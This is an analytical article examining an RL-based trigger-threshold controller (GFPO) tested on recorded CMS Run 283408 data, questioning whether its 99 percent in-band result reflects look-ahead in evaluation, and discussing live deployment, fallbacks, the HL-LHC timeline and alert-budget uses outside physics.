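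| Signal gain on real data | 1% on both triggers | "further" gain, no figure |

Neither abstract explains the change. The June text of *Learning to Trigger* already contained the higher figures, and a later version added only a note referring readers to the code repository. The text on the ICML page is probably older, because conference programmes often show the abstract submitted months earlier.

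Expressing the same results differently cannot explain every change in the table. Converting percentage points to relative gains would raise every in-band figure, because the baseline fraction is below one, but the simulated AD gain fell from 30 to 28 while the others rose. At least some of the underlying results must have changed, perhaps because the team retrained the agents, retuned the baseline, or altered the band or the reward. A greater weight on rate stability could have raised the H_T in-band fraction while reducing the signal gain, but the abstracts do not say whether the team changed that weight.

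The posted figures are better to cite because they agree with the detailed in-band fractions. Between the versions, the H_T gain on real data changed by 16 points while the method's description stayed the same. That change is larger than the chance error expected from 99 batches, so choices in training or evaluation evidently have a large effect on the result.

### Why 99 percent is difficult to explain

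Interpreting an in-band fraction requires knowing the band width and batch size, and neither abstract gives them. With the earlier study's 20,000-event batches and a band from 90 to 110 kHz, even a perfectly centred threshold would keep the rate in band only about 56 percent of the time because of random variation. A controller that fixes its threshold before each batch could not achieve GFPO-F's results on either trigger under these conditions.

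A wider band would raise this limit, but it would also help PID. The next table shows the expected in-band fractions for several bands, assuming 20,000-event batches and slow drift. The last two columns are for simple feedback controllers that correct half or all of the measured error after each batch.

| Band (kHz) | Perfectly centred threshold | Corrects half the error | Corrects all the error |
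|---|---|---|---|
| 90–110 | 56% | 50% | 42% |
| 80–120 | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| 70–130 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 64–136 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

No row comes close to both results. PID's 43 percent fits the first row, but GFPO-F's 99 percent fits only the last, where even the more aggressive feedback controller would reach 94 percent. Larger batches do not resolve the conflict, because they reduce chance scatter for both controllers, just as a wider band does.

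Both results can be right with the widest band only if PID performs extremely badly. Overcorrection could cause this, but PID would need to remove about 1.9 times the measured error after each batch, and at twice the error the oscillations would grow without limit. A sluggish PID would not explain the result either. If the rate under a fixed threshold fell steadily from 100 to 50 kHz, it would stay above 64 kHz for about 70 percent of the run, so PID would be doing worse than no control.

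One possible explanation is that the evaluation scored the agent's threshold on events also used to choose it. GFPO legitimately does this in training, when it filters candidates by their rates on the next batch. But if the test code also sampled several candidates and picked one after calculating their rates on the batch being scored, the agent would have information that no live controller could have. The same problem would arise if the agent's observation included the batch being scored in its summary of "recent" events.

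Emami and colleagues designed their "ideal" controller to look ahead in the data. They call it "impossible to implement in practice" and use it only as an upper limit.

Another possible explanation is that the agent changes the threshold several times within the period over which the team measures the rate, which does not involve looking ahead. If too many events passed in the first part, it could tighten the threshold for the rest. With ten changes per 20,000-event period, a controller could cancel most of the earlier scatter, leaving about 4.5 kHz of scatter from the last tenth. For a fair comparison, PID would have to change the threshold equally often. The result would also be weak evidence of how well the agent handles drift, because the agent would mostly be compensating for random excesses and shortfalls.

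Chen told Castel that about 30 percent of steps had no feasible candidate. That figure cannot describe the H_T test with GFPO-F if the agent chose its actions from the sampled candidates, because the agent was out of band only 1 percent of the time. It is close to the result on the AD trigger, where GFPO-F was out of band 31 percent of the time. An agent that could look ahead would show this match, because it would fail only when no candidate was feasible. The match could also be a coincidence, since the 30 percent may refer to training or to another method.

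Readers can settle the question by checking in the published code whether the evaluation fixes each threshold before it loads any event from the batch it scores. They could also test the trained agent without drift by drawing events at random from one hour of the run, arranging them in batches, and letting the agent control the threshold. If the agent changes the threshold once per batch and keeps the trigger rate between 90 and 110 kHz much more than 56 percent of the time, it must be using information from the batch itself.

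### What the average errors suggest

Wizwand also lists mean absolute errors (the average distance between the measured rate and its target), but without units. The real-data values make sense if they are percentage points of background acceptance, in which case an error of 0.01 would equal 4 kHz.

| Test | New agent, as listed | Earlier controller, as listed | In kHz, if the units are right |
|---|---|---|---|
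| Real run, H_T | 0.012 | 0.033 | 4.8 and 13.2 |
| Real run, AD | 0.022 | 0.035 | 8.8 and 14.0 |
| Simulation, H_T | 0.004 | 0.029 | 1.6 and 11.6 |

Even with a perfect threshold, counting noise in 20,000-event batches gives an average error of about 11 kHz. A feedback controller that corrects half of each error would average about 13 kHz, so the earlier controller's results are close to what a reasonably tuned formula should achieve. The new agent's errors are well below the minimum for any controller that sets one threshold before each batch arrives.

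The simulated H_T result is the most extreme. Each accepted event corresponds to 2 kHz, so an average error of 1.6 kHz is less than one event. Even with a perfect threshold chosen in advance, batches would need about a million events for the average error to be that small.

If the figures and units are correct, poor PID tuning is an unlikely explanation, and a difference in how the evaluation treated the agent is more likely. But the listing gives simulated AD errors of 0.3 for the agent and 2 for the earlier controller, which cannot be in the same units because 2 percentage points of acceptance would equal 800 kHz. The question therefore has to be settled from the tables in *Learning to Trigger* rather than Wizwand's copies.

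According to the same listing, the simulated tests used a held-out 20 percent of the data. The simulated stream runs from high to low pileup, so if the team held out the last fifth, the test would contain only low-pileup events and would show whether the agent can handle conditions beyond those it trained on. A random fifth would cover the whole range of pileup and be an easier test.

### PID's tuning and a simpler baseline

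Emami and colleagues used only simulation to tune their gains, as Ding and colleagues did to train the learned agent, so neither method had an advantage if the new comparison reused those gains. But the earlier controller was PD and the new one is PID, so the baseline may be a new implementation with different gains.

PID gains that minimize the average error may not maximize the time in band, and the agent's reward explicitly gives credit for staying in band. A fair comparison would choose the gains by the same reward or the same in-band measure, with the same batch size, and would tune both methods to a similar extent. For the agent, tuning includes choosing the reward weights, the size of the sampled group and the number of candidates that the filter keeps. If the team chose any of these by comparing results on Run 283408, the run would no longer be a clean test, even without further training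 of the policy.

With a 90–110 kHz band and 20,000-event batches, better tuning could improve PID only modestly. The best feedback rule could approach 56 percent, which is 13 points above PID's result on H_T. That would be a useful gain, but it would close less than a quarter of the gap to GFPO-F.

An even simpler baseline would reset the threshold after every batch to the value that would have accepted exactly the target share of that batch. For the H_T trigger, the controller would sort the 20,000 H_T values, place the cut so that the 50 highest pass, and use that cut for the next batch. This rule has no gains or reward weights to tune and needs no training. It works for both H_T and anomaly scores because it depends only on the order of the values.

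Under the same assumptions, resetting the threshold this way would keep about 42 percent of batches within 90–110 kHz, nearly the same as the 43 and 41 percent reported for PID. Pooling the last five batches and setting the cut to pass the top 250 of their 100,000 events would raise the figure to about 52 percent. The pooled threshold would lag behind the drift, but by only about 1.5 kHz if the uncontrolled rate falls by 0.5 kHz per batch.

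The local search that Emami and colleagues used for two thresholds also relies on the best settings for the current batch being nearly right for the next when conditions change slowly. The main gains reported in *Learning to Trigger* are relative to PID, so they do not show whether the agent beats simply reusing the previous batch's best setting. For a single threshold, beating that rule would be the best justification for training a neural network.

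### What the filter added

Comparing GFPO with PID can't isolate the effect of the filter, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. Deep Q-learning and unfiltered GRPO are closer comparisons, because they are also learning methods for the same problem. Ding and colleagues report that GRPO fails when the distribution of events shifts, whereas GFPO consistently improved the in-band fraction.

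The comparison between GRPO and GFPO could remain informative even if the evaluation has a problem with look-ahead. If both ran through the same test code and chose actions by the same procedure, they would have the same advantage, and the difference between their results would still be evidence about the effect of training. If the test applied GFPO's filter only to GFPO, it would compare a policy that could look ahead with one that could not.

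Comparing GFPO-F with GFPO-FR gives a second, smaller test of how the filter affects the result. GFPO-FR prefers feasible candidates with higher signal efficiency, and its in-band fraction on the AD trigger was 8 points lower than GFPO-F's. The reported loss of in-band h → 4b efficiency on that trigger is for GFPO-F. These results are consistent with a trade-off between stability and signal efficiency, but the uncertainty from 99 batches is too large to establish one. With either filter, the H_T trigger accepts slightly more top-quark pairs overall and fewer h → 4b decays in band.

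Comparing the method with a GRPO run that has the same group size, reward and training time would isolate the filter's effect. Reporting the fraction of groups with no feasible candidate would also be useful. The comparison would need several training runs, because reinforcement learning can produce different policies from different random starting points.

Repeated tests, like Ding's 20 trials of the earlier deep Q-learning agent, can show how much the agent's randomness affects the result. Repeating a test on Run 283408 cannot show how the agent would perform under other beam conditions, because every repetition follows the same decline.

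### Fine-tuning and a test outside physics

The main results on real data use agents that trained only on simulation. Wizwand's listing suggests that *Learning to Trigger* also includes a version that continued to learn during the test on Run 283408. With this fine-tuning, the listed mean absolute error falls from 0.012 to 0.007 for the H_T trigger and from 0.022 to 0.021 for the AD trigger. If these values are right, fine-tuning helped the H_T trigger much more than the AD trigger.

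The listing also gives the earlier controller an H_T error of 0.003 in the fine-tuned comparison, which would make it better than the new agent. This is probably a misprint or an extraction error, because the same controller has an H_T error of 0.033 in the ordinary comparison and an AD error of 0.035 in both. A missing digit is more plausible than a tenfold improvement on one trigger with no change on the other.

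Fine-tuning on the run is fair if the agent learns only from past batches, since a live controller could also update itself after each batch. If the agent trains on the whole run and then replays it, it is scored on events it has already trained on. PID should also be allowed to update its gains from past batches, because otherwise only one method would benefit from local data.

Wizwand lists one result outside physics, on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a collection of time series, such as server measurements, with labelled anomalies. The new method has an F1 score of 21.6 and the earlier controller 5.9. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, on a scale where 100 is perfect. If both shares were equal, a score of 21.6 would mean that nearly four in five alarms were false and the method missed nearly four in five anomalies.

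The improvement over the earlier controller would still be large in relative terms. But the method is designed primarily to hold an alarm rate steady, not to detect anomalies. Its F1 score depends heavily on how well the underlying anomaly score separates normal from unusual data, and on the alarm rate the experimenter chooses. A more relevant result would be how closely the method held a fixed number of alarms per day, and how many true anomalies it found within that limit.

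According to Castel's interview, the method could manage a limited number of alerts in cybersecurity, fraud detection, clinical systems and industrial monitoring. These areas resemble the trigger because staff can examine only a limited number of alerts, and conditions change over time. The uses are still proposals, and the NAB score is weak evidence that the method would work for any of them.

### One recorded run and the claim to be first

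Run 283408 is a useful test of transfer from simulation, because an agent that had merely memorized suitable thresholds would probably fail on real data. If the evaluation was fair, a high in-band fraction would show that the agent can adjust to the differences between simulated and real data without new training.

An agent that handles this one slow decline well might still react badly to a sudden jump in background or a failing detector component. The 99 batches come from a single sequence, so they provide much less information about varied conditions than 99 separate runs would.

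The public CMS data cover two periods of 2016 and include other runs that could be used for an offline check. The second-longest, Run 283876, supplied the training data for the AD trigger's network, so it would not be an independent test of that trigger. The H_T trigger needs no trained network, and its agent learned from simulation, so Run 283876 would be a straightforward second test of that agent unless the team used the run to make choices about it. Shorter runs could be used to check whether the results depend on starting at a particular level of pileup.

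The team says that, to its knowledge, it is the first to demonstrate trigger control by reinforcement learning on real LHC collision data. This narrow claim is plausible. Emami and colleagues had already controlled the same triggers on the same run, but only with feedback and search rules.

"Real" describes only the recorded background, since the signal events are simulated. If a corrected evaluation reduced the 56-point gain to a few points, running a learned policy on recorded LHC collisions would still be a first, but the case for preferring that policy to a simple feedback rule would be much weaker.

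## What running it on a live detector would require

In the tests on Run 283408, each policy moved a single threshold and could use the whole Level-1 budget of 100 kHz. On a working detector, hundreds of rules share that budget. The CMS Level-1 hardware has room for 512, according to *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions*. Lowering one threshold leaves less of the budget for the other rules, so a live controller must divide the budget among the rules as well as stay within it.

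### Two triggers sharing 100 kHz

Emami and colleagues tried this with the H_T and anomaly-detection (AD) triggers running side by side. Their combined rate is less than the sum of the two, because some events pass both. If the H_T trigger accepts 60 kHz, the AD trigger accepts 55 kHz, and the overlap is 15 kHz, the readout receives 100 kHz. Many other pairs of thresholds give the same total, so a target rate alone does not determine which pair to use. Separate feedback loops would each need their own target, and someone would have to choose those targets without knowing how the overlap will change.

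The team instead looked for the pair of thresholds that minimizes a cost function. The simplest version has one term for the total rate and one for signal efficiency, and it treats the two triggers alike. In every version, missing a goal by the amount the team considers acceptable adds 1 to the cost.

A version meant for new and unproven triggers reserves half the budget for events that only the AD trigger accepts:

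cost = |total rate − 100 kHz| / (4 kHz) + |top-quark efficiency − 0.9| / 0.05 + |AD-only rate − 50 kHz| / (16 kHz).

A menu with a total rate of 102 kHz, a top-quark efficiency of 88 percent and an AD-only rate of 42 kHz would receive a penalty of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4. In simulation, this penalty function kept the H_T trigger's rate near 50 kHz. Overall signal efficiency followed much the same pattern as before, because it depends mainly on the total rate.

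The efficiency term penalizes keeping 95 percent of top-quark pairs as heavily as keeping 85 percent. Either trigger alone keeps more than 90 percent in simulation, and reducing that to 90 percent would require cuts so tight that the total rate would miss its target. A penalty that applied only below 90 percent would avoid this conflict with the rate target.

Another version counts the computing time that accepted events use later, in the high-level trigger. In CMS timing studies, jet algorithms took about 150 of the average 600 milliseconds per event. The team therefore assigned 1 unit to an event that passes only the H_T trigger, which might need little more than jet algorithms, and 4 units to any event that passes the AD trigger. The penalty starts when the average exceeds 2.5 units, which happens when more than half of accepted events pass the AD trigger. A separate term rises with the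 number of jets. With this version, the H_T trigger supplied most of the events without a significant loss of signal. The team describes its computing-time estimates as a toy model, and a real experiment would have to measure its own.

### From two thresholds to hundreds

The team first checked that the cost functions made sense by using its look-ahead controller. The best pair of thresholds fluctuated slightly at random but mostly moved smoothly within one region, so a practical controller can search close to its current setting. The team's local grid search, which uses only batches that have already arrived, kept the total rate near the target under all three cost functions, both in simulation and on Run 283408.

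A grid like this becomes impractical as the menu grows, because ten values for each of ten thresholds already make ten billion combinations. Moving one threshold at a time would take only 4,000 trials for a menu of 400 rules, but the search could get stuck, because most improvements under a fixed budget require loosening one threshold while tightening another.

According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, the GFPO team's next step is to apply the feasibility filter to all the thresholds jointly. The trainer would sample whole sets of threshold changes, calculate the total rate each set would give, and favour the sets whose total stays in band. A single policy would have to choose all the changes together.

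GFPO-FR, the filter that ranks feasible candidates by signal efficiency, should be more useful for a menu of many thresholds than it was for one trigger. With a single threshold, accepting more signal always means accepting more background, so the filter mostly selects candidates near the top of the band. Two menus with the same total rate can have very different signal efficiencies, and the filter would rank the more efficient one higher.

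Training would be harder, though. Suppose 100 rules each contribute 1 kHz of separate events, and each step raises or lowers a rule's rate by 0.2 kHz. If a surge in background brings the total to 120 kHz, at least 75 of the 100 thresholds must tighten to bring it down to 110 kHz. A policy that picked each direction at random would manage this about once in 3.5 million tries, so a group of ordinary size would almost never contain a feasible candidate. The policy could still learn from the candidates that came closest, but slowly, because all 100 steps in a set receive the same advantage whether or not they helped. Adding one step that tightens every rule at once would make the recovery much easier to find.

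LHCb, the LHC experiment that specializes in particles containing bottom quarks, has already automated part of the work of choosing trigger settings. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) describes a tool that divides the output of the first trigger stage, about a million events a second, among dozens of selection rules. It looks for the settings that keep the most decays of interest. Emami and colleagues cite this work as a precedent, but the tool chooses settings in advance and doesn't adjust them during a fill.

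The two stages of the trigger also need to be coordinated. Loosening a Level-1 cut achieves nothing if the matching high-level rule still rejects the extra events. The high-level trigger has its own limits, which vary with the data format. CMS writes out between 2,000 and 20,000 events a second, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). The upper part of that range includes "parked" data, which CMS stores without reconstructing right away. An agent that controlled only Level-1 would need information on the remaining capacity for each format.

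### Microseconds for events, seconds for thresholds

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* lists the latency of hardware triggers among the obstacles to live use. For each event, the hardware has to calculate H_T or an anomaly score and compare it with the threshold within about 4 microseconds. The agent only supplies the threshold, so it does not have to meet this limit and can run on an ordinary computer next to the trigger.

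CMS already computes anomaly scores within the few microseconds allowed for a Level-1 trigger decision. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) describes the two anomaly triggers that run in the Level-1 hardware, AXOL1TL and CICADA. Emami and colleagues kept their network to a similar size, with one layer to compress the event and one to rebuild it, so that it would suit the same kind of chip.

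The agent's speed depends on how long it takes to measure a rate. Counting 10,000 events gives a precision of 1 percent. Collecting that many is quick for the whole menu but slow for individual rules, many of which accept few events. For example, *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) puts the "pure" rate budget of CICADA's medium setting at about 150 events a second.

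| Rate to measure | Events per second | Time to count 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Level-1 menu | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| A rule with 1 percent of the budget | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| CICADA, medium setting | 150 | 67 seconds |
| CMS's 2018 H_T rule in the high-level trigger | 16 | 10 minutes |

A fast controller can therefore manage the total rate, but the thresholds of rare triggers need a slower controller or a model that predicts their rates from more common events.

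CMS divides its data into "luminosity sections" of about 23 seconds, and changing thresholds only at the start of a section would fit that practice. The Level-1 trigger accepts about 2.3 million events per section, so the measured total rate varies randomly by less than 0.1 kHz. A drift of 0.5 kHz every ten minutes, the illustrative figure used for Run 283408, amounts to 0.02 kHz per section, which a simple feedback rule would easily follow. Live data would therefore remove most of the noise that made the replay difficult, leaving a learned agent much less room to do better on ordinary drift.

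Sudden overloads are a harder test. Suppose a fault raises the rate to 160 kHz when the readout can take only 100 kHz, and each update can lower the rate by at most 10 kHz. The readout would at first lose more than a third of the events the trigger accepted. With one update per section, the agent would need almost two minutes to reach 110 kHz. Updating every second would cut that time to five seconds.

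### Judging a looser threshold from live data

The events a trigger has already accepted include every event that would pass a tighter cut, so a controller can use them to evaluate one. It can't use them to evaluate a looser cut, because the trigger has discarded the additional events that cut would accept. The replay avoided this problem by using zero-bias events. CMS also trains CICADA on zero-bias events, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

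The zero-bias stream has too few events for live control. In Run 283408 it supplied 34 events a second. At that rate, one event above the usual cut arrives about every 12 seconds, and a controller would have to wait more than eight hours to measure an extra 4 kHz of background between two cuts to within 10 percent.

Two additions could solve this. The Level-1 hardware applies its rules to every crossing, so it could count how many crossings pass each of several alternative cuts without recording any of them. Those counts would give the background rate for each candidate threshold almost immediately. Physicists could also add a looser copy of the rule and keep only one in a thousand events that satisfy it. If the looser rule accepted events at 150 kHz, the copy would add 150 events a second, or 0.15 percent of the budget. In one minute, it would record about 3,000 complete events that pass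 the looser cut but fail a 100 kHz cut, and physicists could study them.

During training, the agent receives a summary of all recent background events, most of which are well below the threshold. On a live detector, a summary built only from accepted events would leave out everything below the threshold, so the agent would receive inputs unlike any it had trained on. The hardware would have to build the summary from all bunch crossings or a random sample of them.

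An unbiased sample of real events contains too few signal events to measure signal efficiency. The library of simulated signal events that Emami and colleagues propose could make this measurement possible, but it would need regular checks against known decays. An outdated simulation could cause the budget to be divided wrongly even while the total rate stayed on target.

### Knowing which threshold applied

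To measure how often a process occurs, physicists divide the number of events they find by the share the trigger would have kept. That share depends on the threshold at the time. Suppose the H_T threshold is 228 GeV while the LHC delivers the first 60 percent of a run's collisions, and 220 GeV for the rest. An event at 224 GeV could pass only in the later part, so a simulated event with that H_T must count as 0.4 of an event. Physicists could avoid this weighting by requiring an H_T above 228 GeV for the whole run, but that would discard the events gained by lowering the threshold.

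Recording the thresholds is easy. A run as long as run 283408 contains about 2,500 luminosity sections, and storing 400 thresholds for each would take about a million numbers. The agent's fixed list of steps also limits how many different thresholds can occur. Steps of 2 GeV between 200 and 240 GeV allow only 21, so physicists could calculate the efficiency for each one in advance.

The weights are simple to calculate only if the trigger fixes its threshold before an event arrives. If the threshold for a section depended on events in that section, an event could affect its own chance of acceptance, and the correction would be much harder to calculate. Updating the threshold at section boundaries prevents this. The simulation must also reproduce the link between threshold and pileup, since the agent will tend to choose lower thresholds when pileup is low.

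Existing records would need some redesign, because trigger settings are supposed to stay fixed during a run. Emami and colleagues leave how to keep these records to future work. A full record would probably also include the policy version and the inputs behind each change, so that someone could later replay a decision that looked wrong.

### Override and fallback

Emami and colleagues also leave open how operators would intervene. Operators would need more than a switch that turns the agent off, because an agent that works as intended can hide a fault. Suppose a calorimeter cell becomes noisy and adds false energy to many events. With a fixed threshold, the trigger rate jumps and the shift crew investigates. An agent would raise the threshold until the rate returned to normal, so the crew would lose its usual warning and the trigger would lose signal until somebody checked the threshold.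 Operators would therefore also need an alarm for thresholds that move further than the beam conditions can explain.

If a counter failed and the measured rate dropped to zero, the agent would lower the threshold at every update until it reached the lowest allowed value. That minimum has to be high enough for the readout to handle the rate at the busiest moment of a fill, or the system needs a second, independent measurement of the rate.

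The natural fallback is the existing schedule of settings for each level of luminosity. A monitoring program could switch to it if the agent stopped responding, if its inputs went out of range, or if the trigger rate stayed outside its target band for several updates. Freezing the agent's last threshold would be less safe, because that threshold might have caused the problem. Experts would still have to design menus by hand to keep the schedule up to date, at least at first, so the agent would save less labour than "self-driving" implies.

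Before giving an agent control, an experiment could run it in parallel with the existing system. Belle II, an electron–positron experiment in Japan, has compared a neural-network trigger with its existing calorimeter trigger in this way. *Commissioning and Low Latency Operation of the Graph Neural Network Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2026) reports both triggers' rates in a May 2026 run with colliding beams and a June 2026 run with cosmic rays only. In the run with beams, the neural-network trigger's rate was higher than the existing trigger's before the team applied the network's signal classifier, and well below it afterward.

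Running a threshold agent in parallel, without letting it control the trigger, would be unusually informative because the threshold does not affect the collisions. The agent could propose a threshold for each section, and the hardware counters would show the rate it would have produced. In a talk presenting the self-driving trigger, Salvi (2025) listed a real-time test and more trigger paths among the team's next steps.

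### No beams until 2030

The method cannot be tried on a live LHC detector until the collider restarts as the High-Luminosity LHC, which CERN plans for mid-2030. Teams have been dismantling the machine on either side of ATLAS and CMS since 7 September 2026 to replace 28 superconducting magnets, according to CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*. The first of the new focusing magnets should reach the tunnel at the start of 2029.

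The upgraded machine will have less of the drift that the agent learned to correct. Lamont (2017), in *Commissioning and Operation*, calls luminosity levelling an "obligatory operational principle" for that machine, because the beams could otherwise produce far more pileup than the experiments can accept. *High Luminosity Large Hadron Collider HL-LHC* (2017) gives another reason to limit peak luminosity, which is that collision debris heats the nearby magnets. For a pileup of 140, *Machine Layout and Performance* (2017) projected 8.1 hours of levelling in an ideal fill of 9.4 hours.

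On that plan, luminosity would fall only in the last 14 percent of the fill. The PD controller's largest gain in signal over a fixed threshold was 25 percent, on Run 283408, where pileup fell throughout. If the same gain applied only to the last 14 percent, the average gain over the fill would be about 3.5 percent. The real gain would probably be lower, because luminosity would decline for only 1.3 hours instead of 16. The plan dates from 2017 and its details may have changed, but levelling remains central to the design.

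Some variation will remain during levelling. Operators can hold the luminosity steady by changing how tightly they focus the beams, the angle at which the beams cross, or the tilt of the bunches. These changes can alter how densely collisions are packed along the beam line, even when the number of collisions stays constant. This density may matter more after the upgrade, when the CMS Level-1 trigger will use particle tracks for the first time. *Using AI on FPGAs for the CMS Overlap Muon Track Finder* (2025) gives the trigger's new time limit as 12.5 microseconds, up from 3.8, partly to allow time to process those tracks. Tracks should also let Level-1 estimate the number of collision points, which the tested AD trigger needed as an input and the old hardware could not supply.

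Automatic control may be most useful in the first months after the restart. Physicists will have to set thresholds for new detectors and new trigger hardware largely from simulation, and simulated rates can be wrong, as the different H_T cuts for simulated and real 2016 data showed. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) reports that before Run 3, CMS adjusted simulated events to the pileup it expected under levelling and used them to check its menu against the 100 kHz budget. A feedback controller could correct remaining errors within minutes of the first collisions, though a simple formula might do this as well as a learned policy.

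The existing agent would need retraining because it learned from collisions with 2016 levels of pileup. The shutdown leaves time for that and for tests on the new electronics. CERN's *Next Generation HEP Triggers Proposal* (2024) sets out a research programme for improving triggers in the high-luminosity period, and such tests could be part of a programme like this. Nobody has yet tested GFPO on data from ATLAS or LHCb.

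### Neural networks already in the trigger

By the time the LHC stopped, AI was selecting events in both general-purpose experiments. At CMS, AXOL1TL uses reconstructed objects such as muons and jets, while CICADA uses raw energy deposits from the calorimeter and is better at finding events with many low-energy particles. According to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, the events that only these two triggers collected in 2024 made up less than 1 percent of the Level-1 rate. As a check, physicists plotted the masses of muon pairs in AXOL1TL's events and found clear peaks from known particles, including the Z boson.

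*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* reports that ATLAS deployed GELATO, its first anomaly trigger of this type, for the 2026 data. Other networks target particular processes. Since early 2026, CMS has used one at both levels of its trigger to find pairs of Higgs bosons. Its developers worked for over three years and improved filtering efficiency by more than 20 percent, according to the University of Hamburg's *Artificial Intelligence Speeds Up Higgs Research at CERN* (2026). CMS also uses neural networks to identify jets in its high-level trigger, and *Advancing the CMS Level-1 Trigger* (2025) develops this method for the upgraded Level-1 hardware.

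These systems show that collaborations will let a validated neural network discard collisions permanently, but they are weaker precedents for an agent that moves thresholds. Physicists can test a fixed network on stored events, install it, and know that it will always treat the same input the same way. An agent changes the selection during the run, so physicists also have to validate how it behaves over time.

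A threshold agent would also have to handle updates to the networks. In 2025 CMS moved AXOL1TL to its fifth version and redefined the anomaly score as the squared reconstruction error, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026). A new definition can change the scale of the scores, and an agent trained on the old scale could then move the threshold in steps that are far too large or too small. Expressing the steps as changes in the share of events accepted, instead of in units of score, would make the agent less dependent on any one version.

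### Alert budgets outside physics

Castel lists Chen's proposed uses outside physics as cybersecurity, fraud detection, clinical systems and industrial monitoring. In each, a program scores a stream of events and raises an alert when a score is above some threshold. An organization that stores every score can also calculate how many alerts a different threshold would have raised, which GFPO needs for training.

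A simpler method would often keep to the budget exactly. For example, a fraud team that can review 200 transactions a day could rank the day's transactions by score and take the top 200. The Level-1 trigger cannot do this because it must decide on each event within microseconds. Threshold control makes sense where an alert cannot wait, as with a card payment at a till or an alarm at a hospital bedside.

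Holding the alert rate constant can also be the wrong goal. Nearly all events the trigger accepts are background, so a rise in its rate almost never means more signal. In a hospital, however, a rise in alarms may mean that more patients are deteriorating, and a controller that holds the rate constant would raise the threshold and suppress some of those alarms just when staff needed them. It would do the same during a cyberattack, and an attacker who knew this could send harmless but suspicious-looking traffic to push the threshold up before the real intrusion.

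Fraudsters, unlike proton collisions, respond to the threshold. If they learn that payments below a certain amount go through, they will make smaller payments. Replaying old transactions with a different threshold would then give the wrong answer, because the fraudsters would have behaved differently. Labels are also harder to get. A physicist can simulate a top-quark decay, but a bank mostly finds out about fraud from the cases it investigates or from later complaints, so its labels are biased towards transactions it already suspected.

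Low alarm counts would also limit the benefit. If alarms were independent, a ward with a budget of 20 a day would have between 18 and 22 on only about 42 percent of days, even with a perfectly set threshold. Industrial monitoring looks like the best match among the four, provided that the controller checks for sensor noise and a separate rule handles dangerous readings. Machines do not adapt to avoid detection, and a plant can produce enough readings to measure a rate well. Even there, a learned policy would first have to outperform a threshold that engineers reset each day from the previous day's scores.
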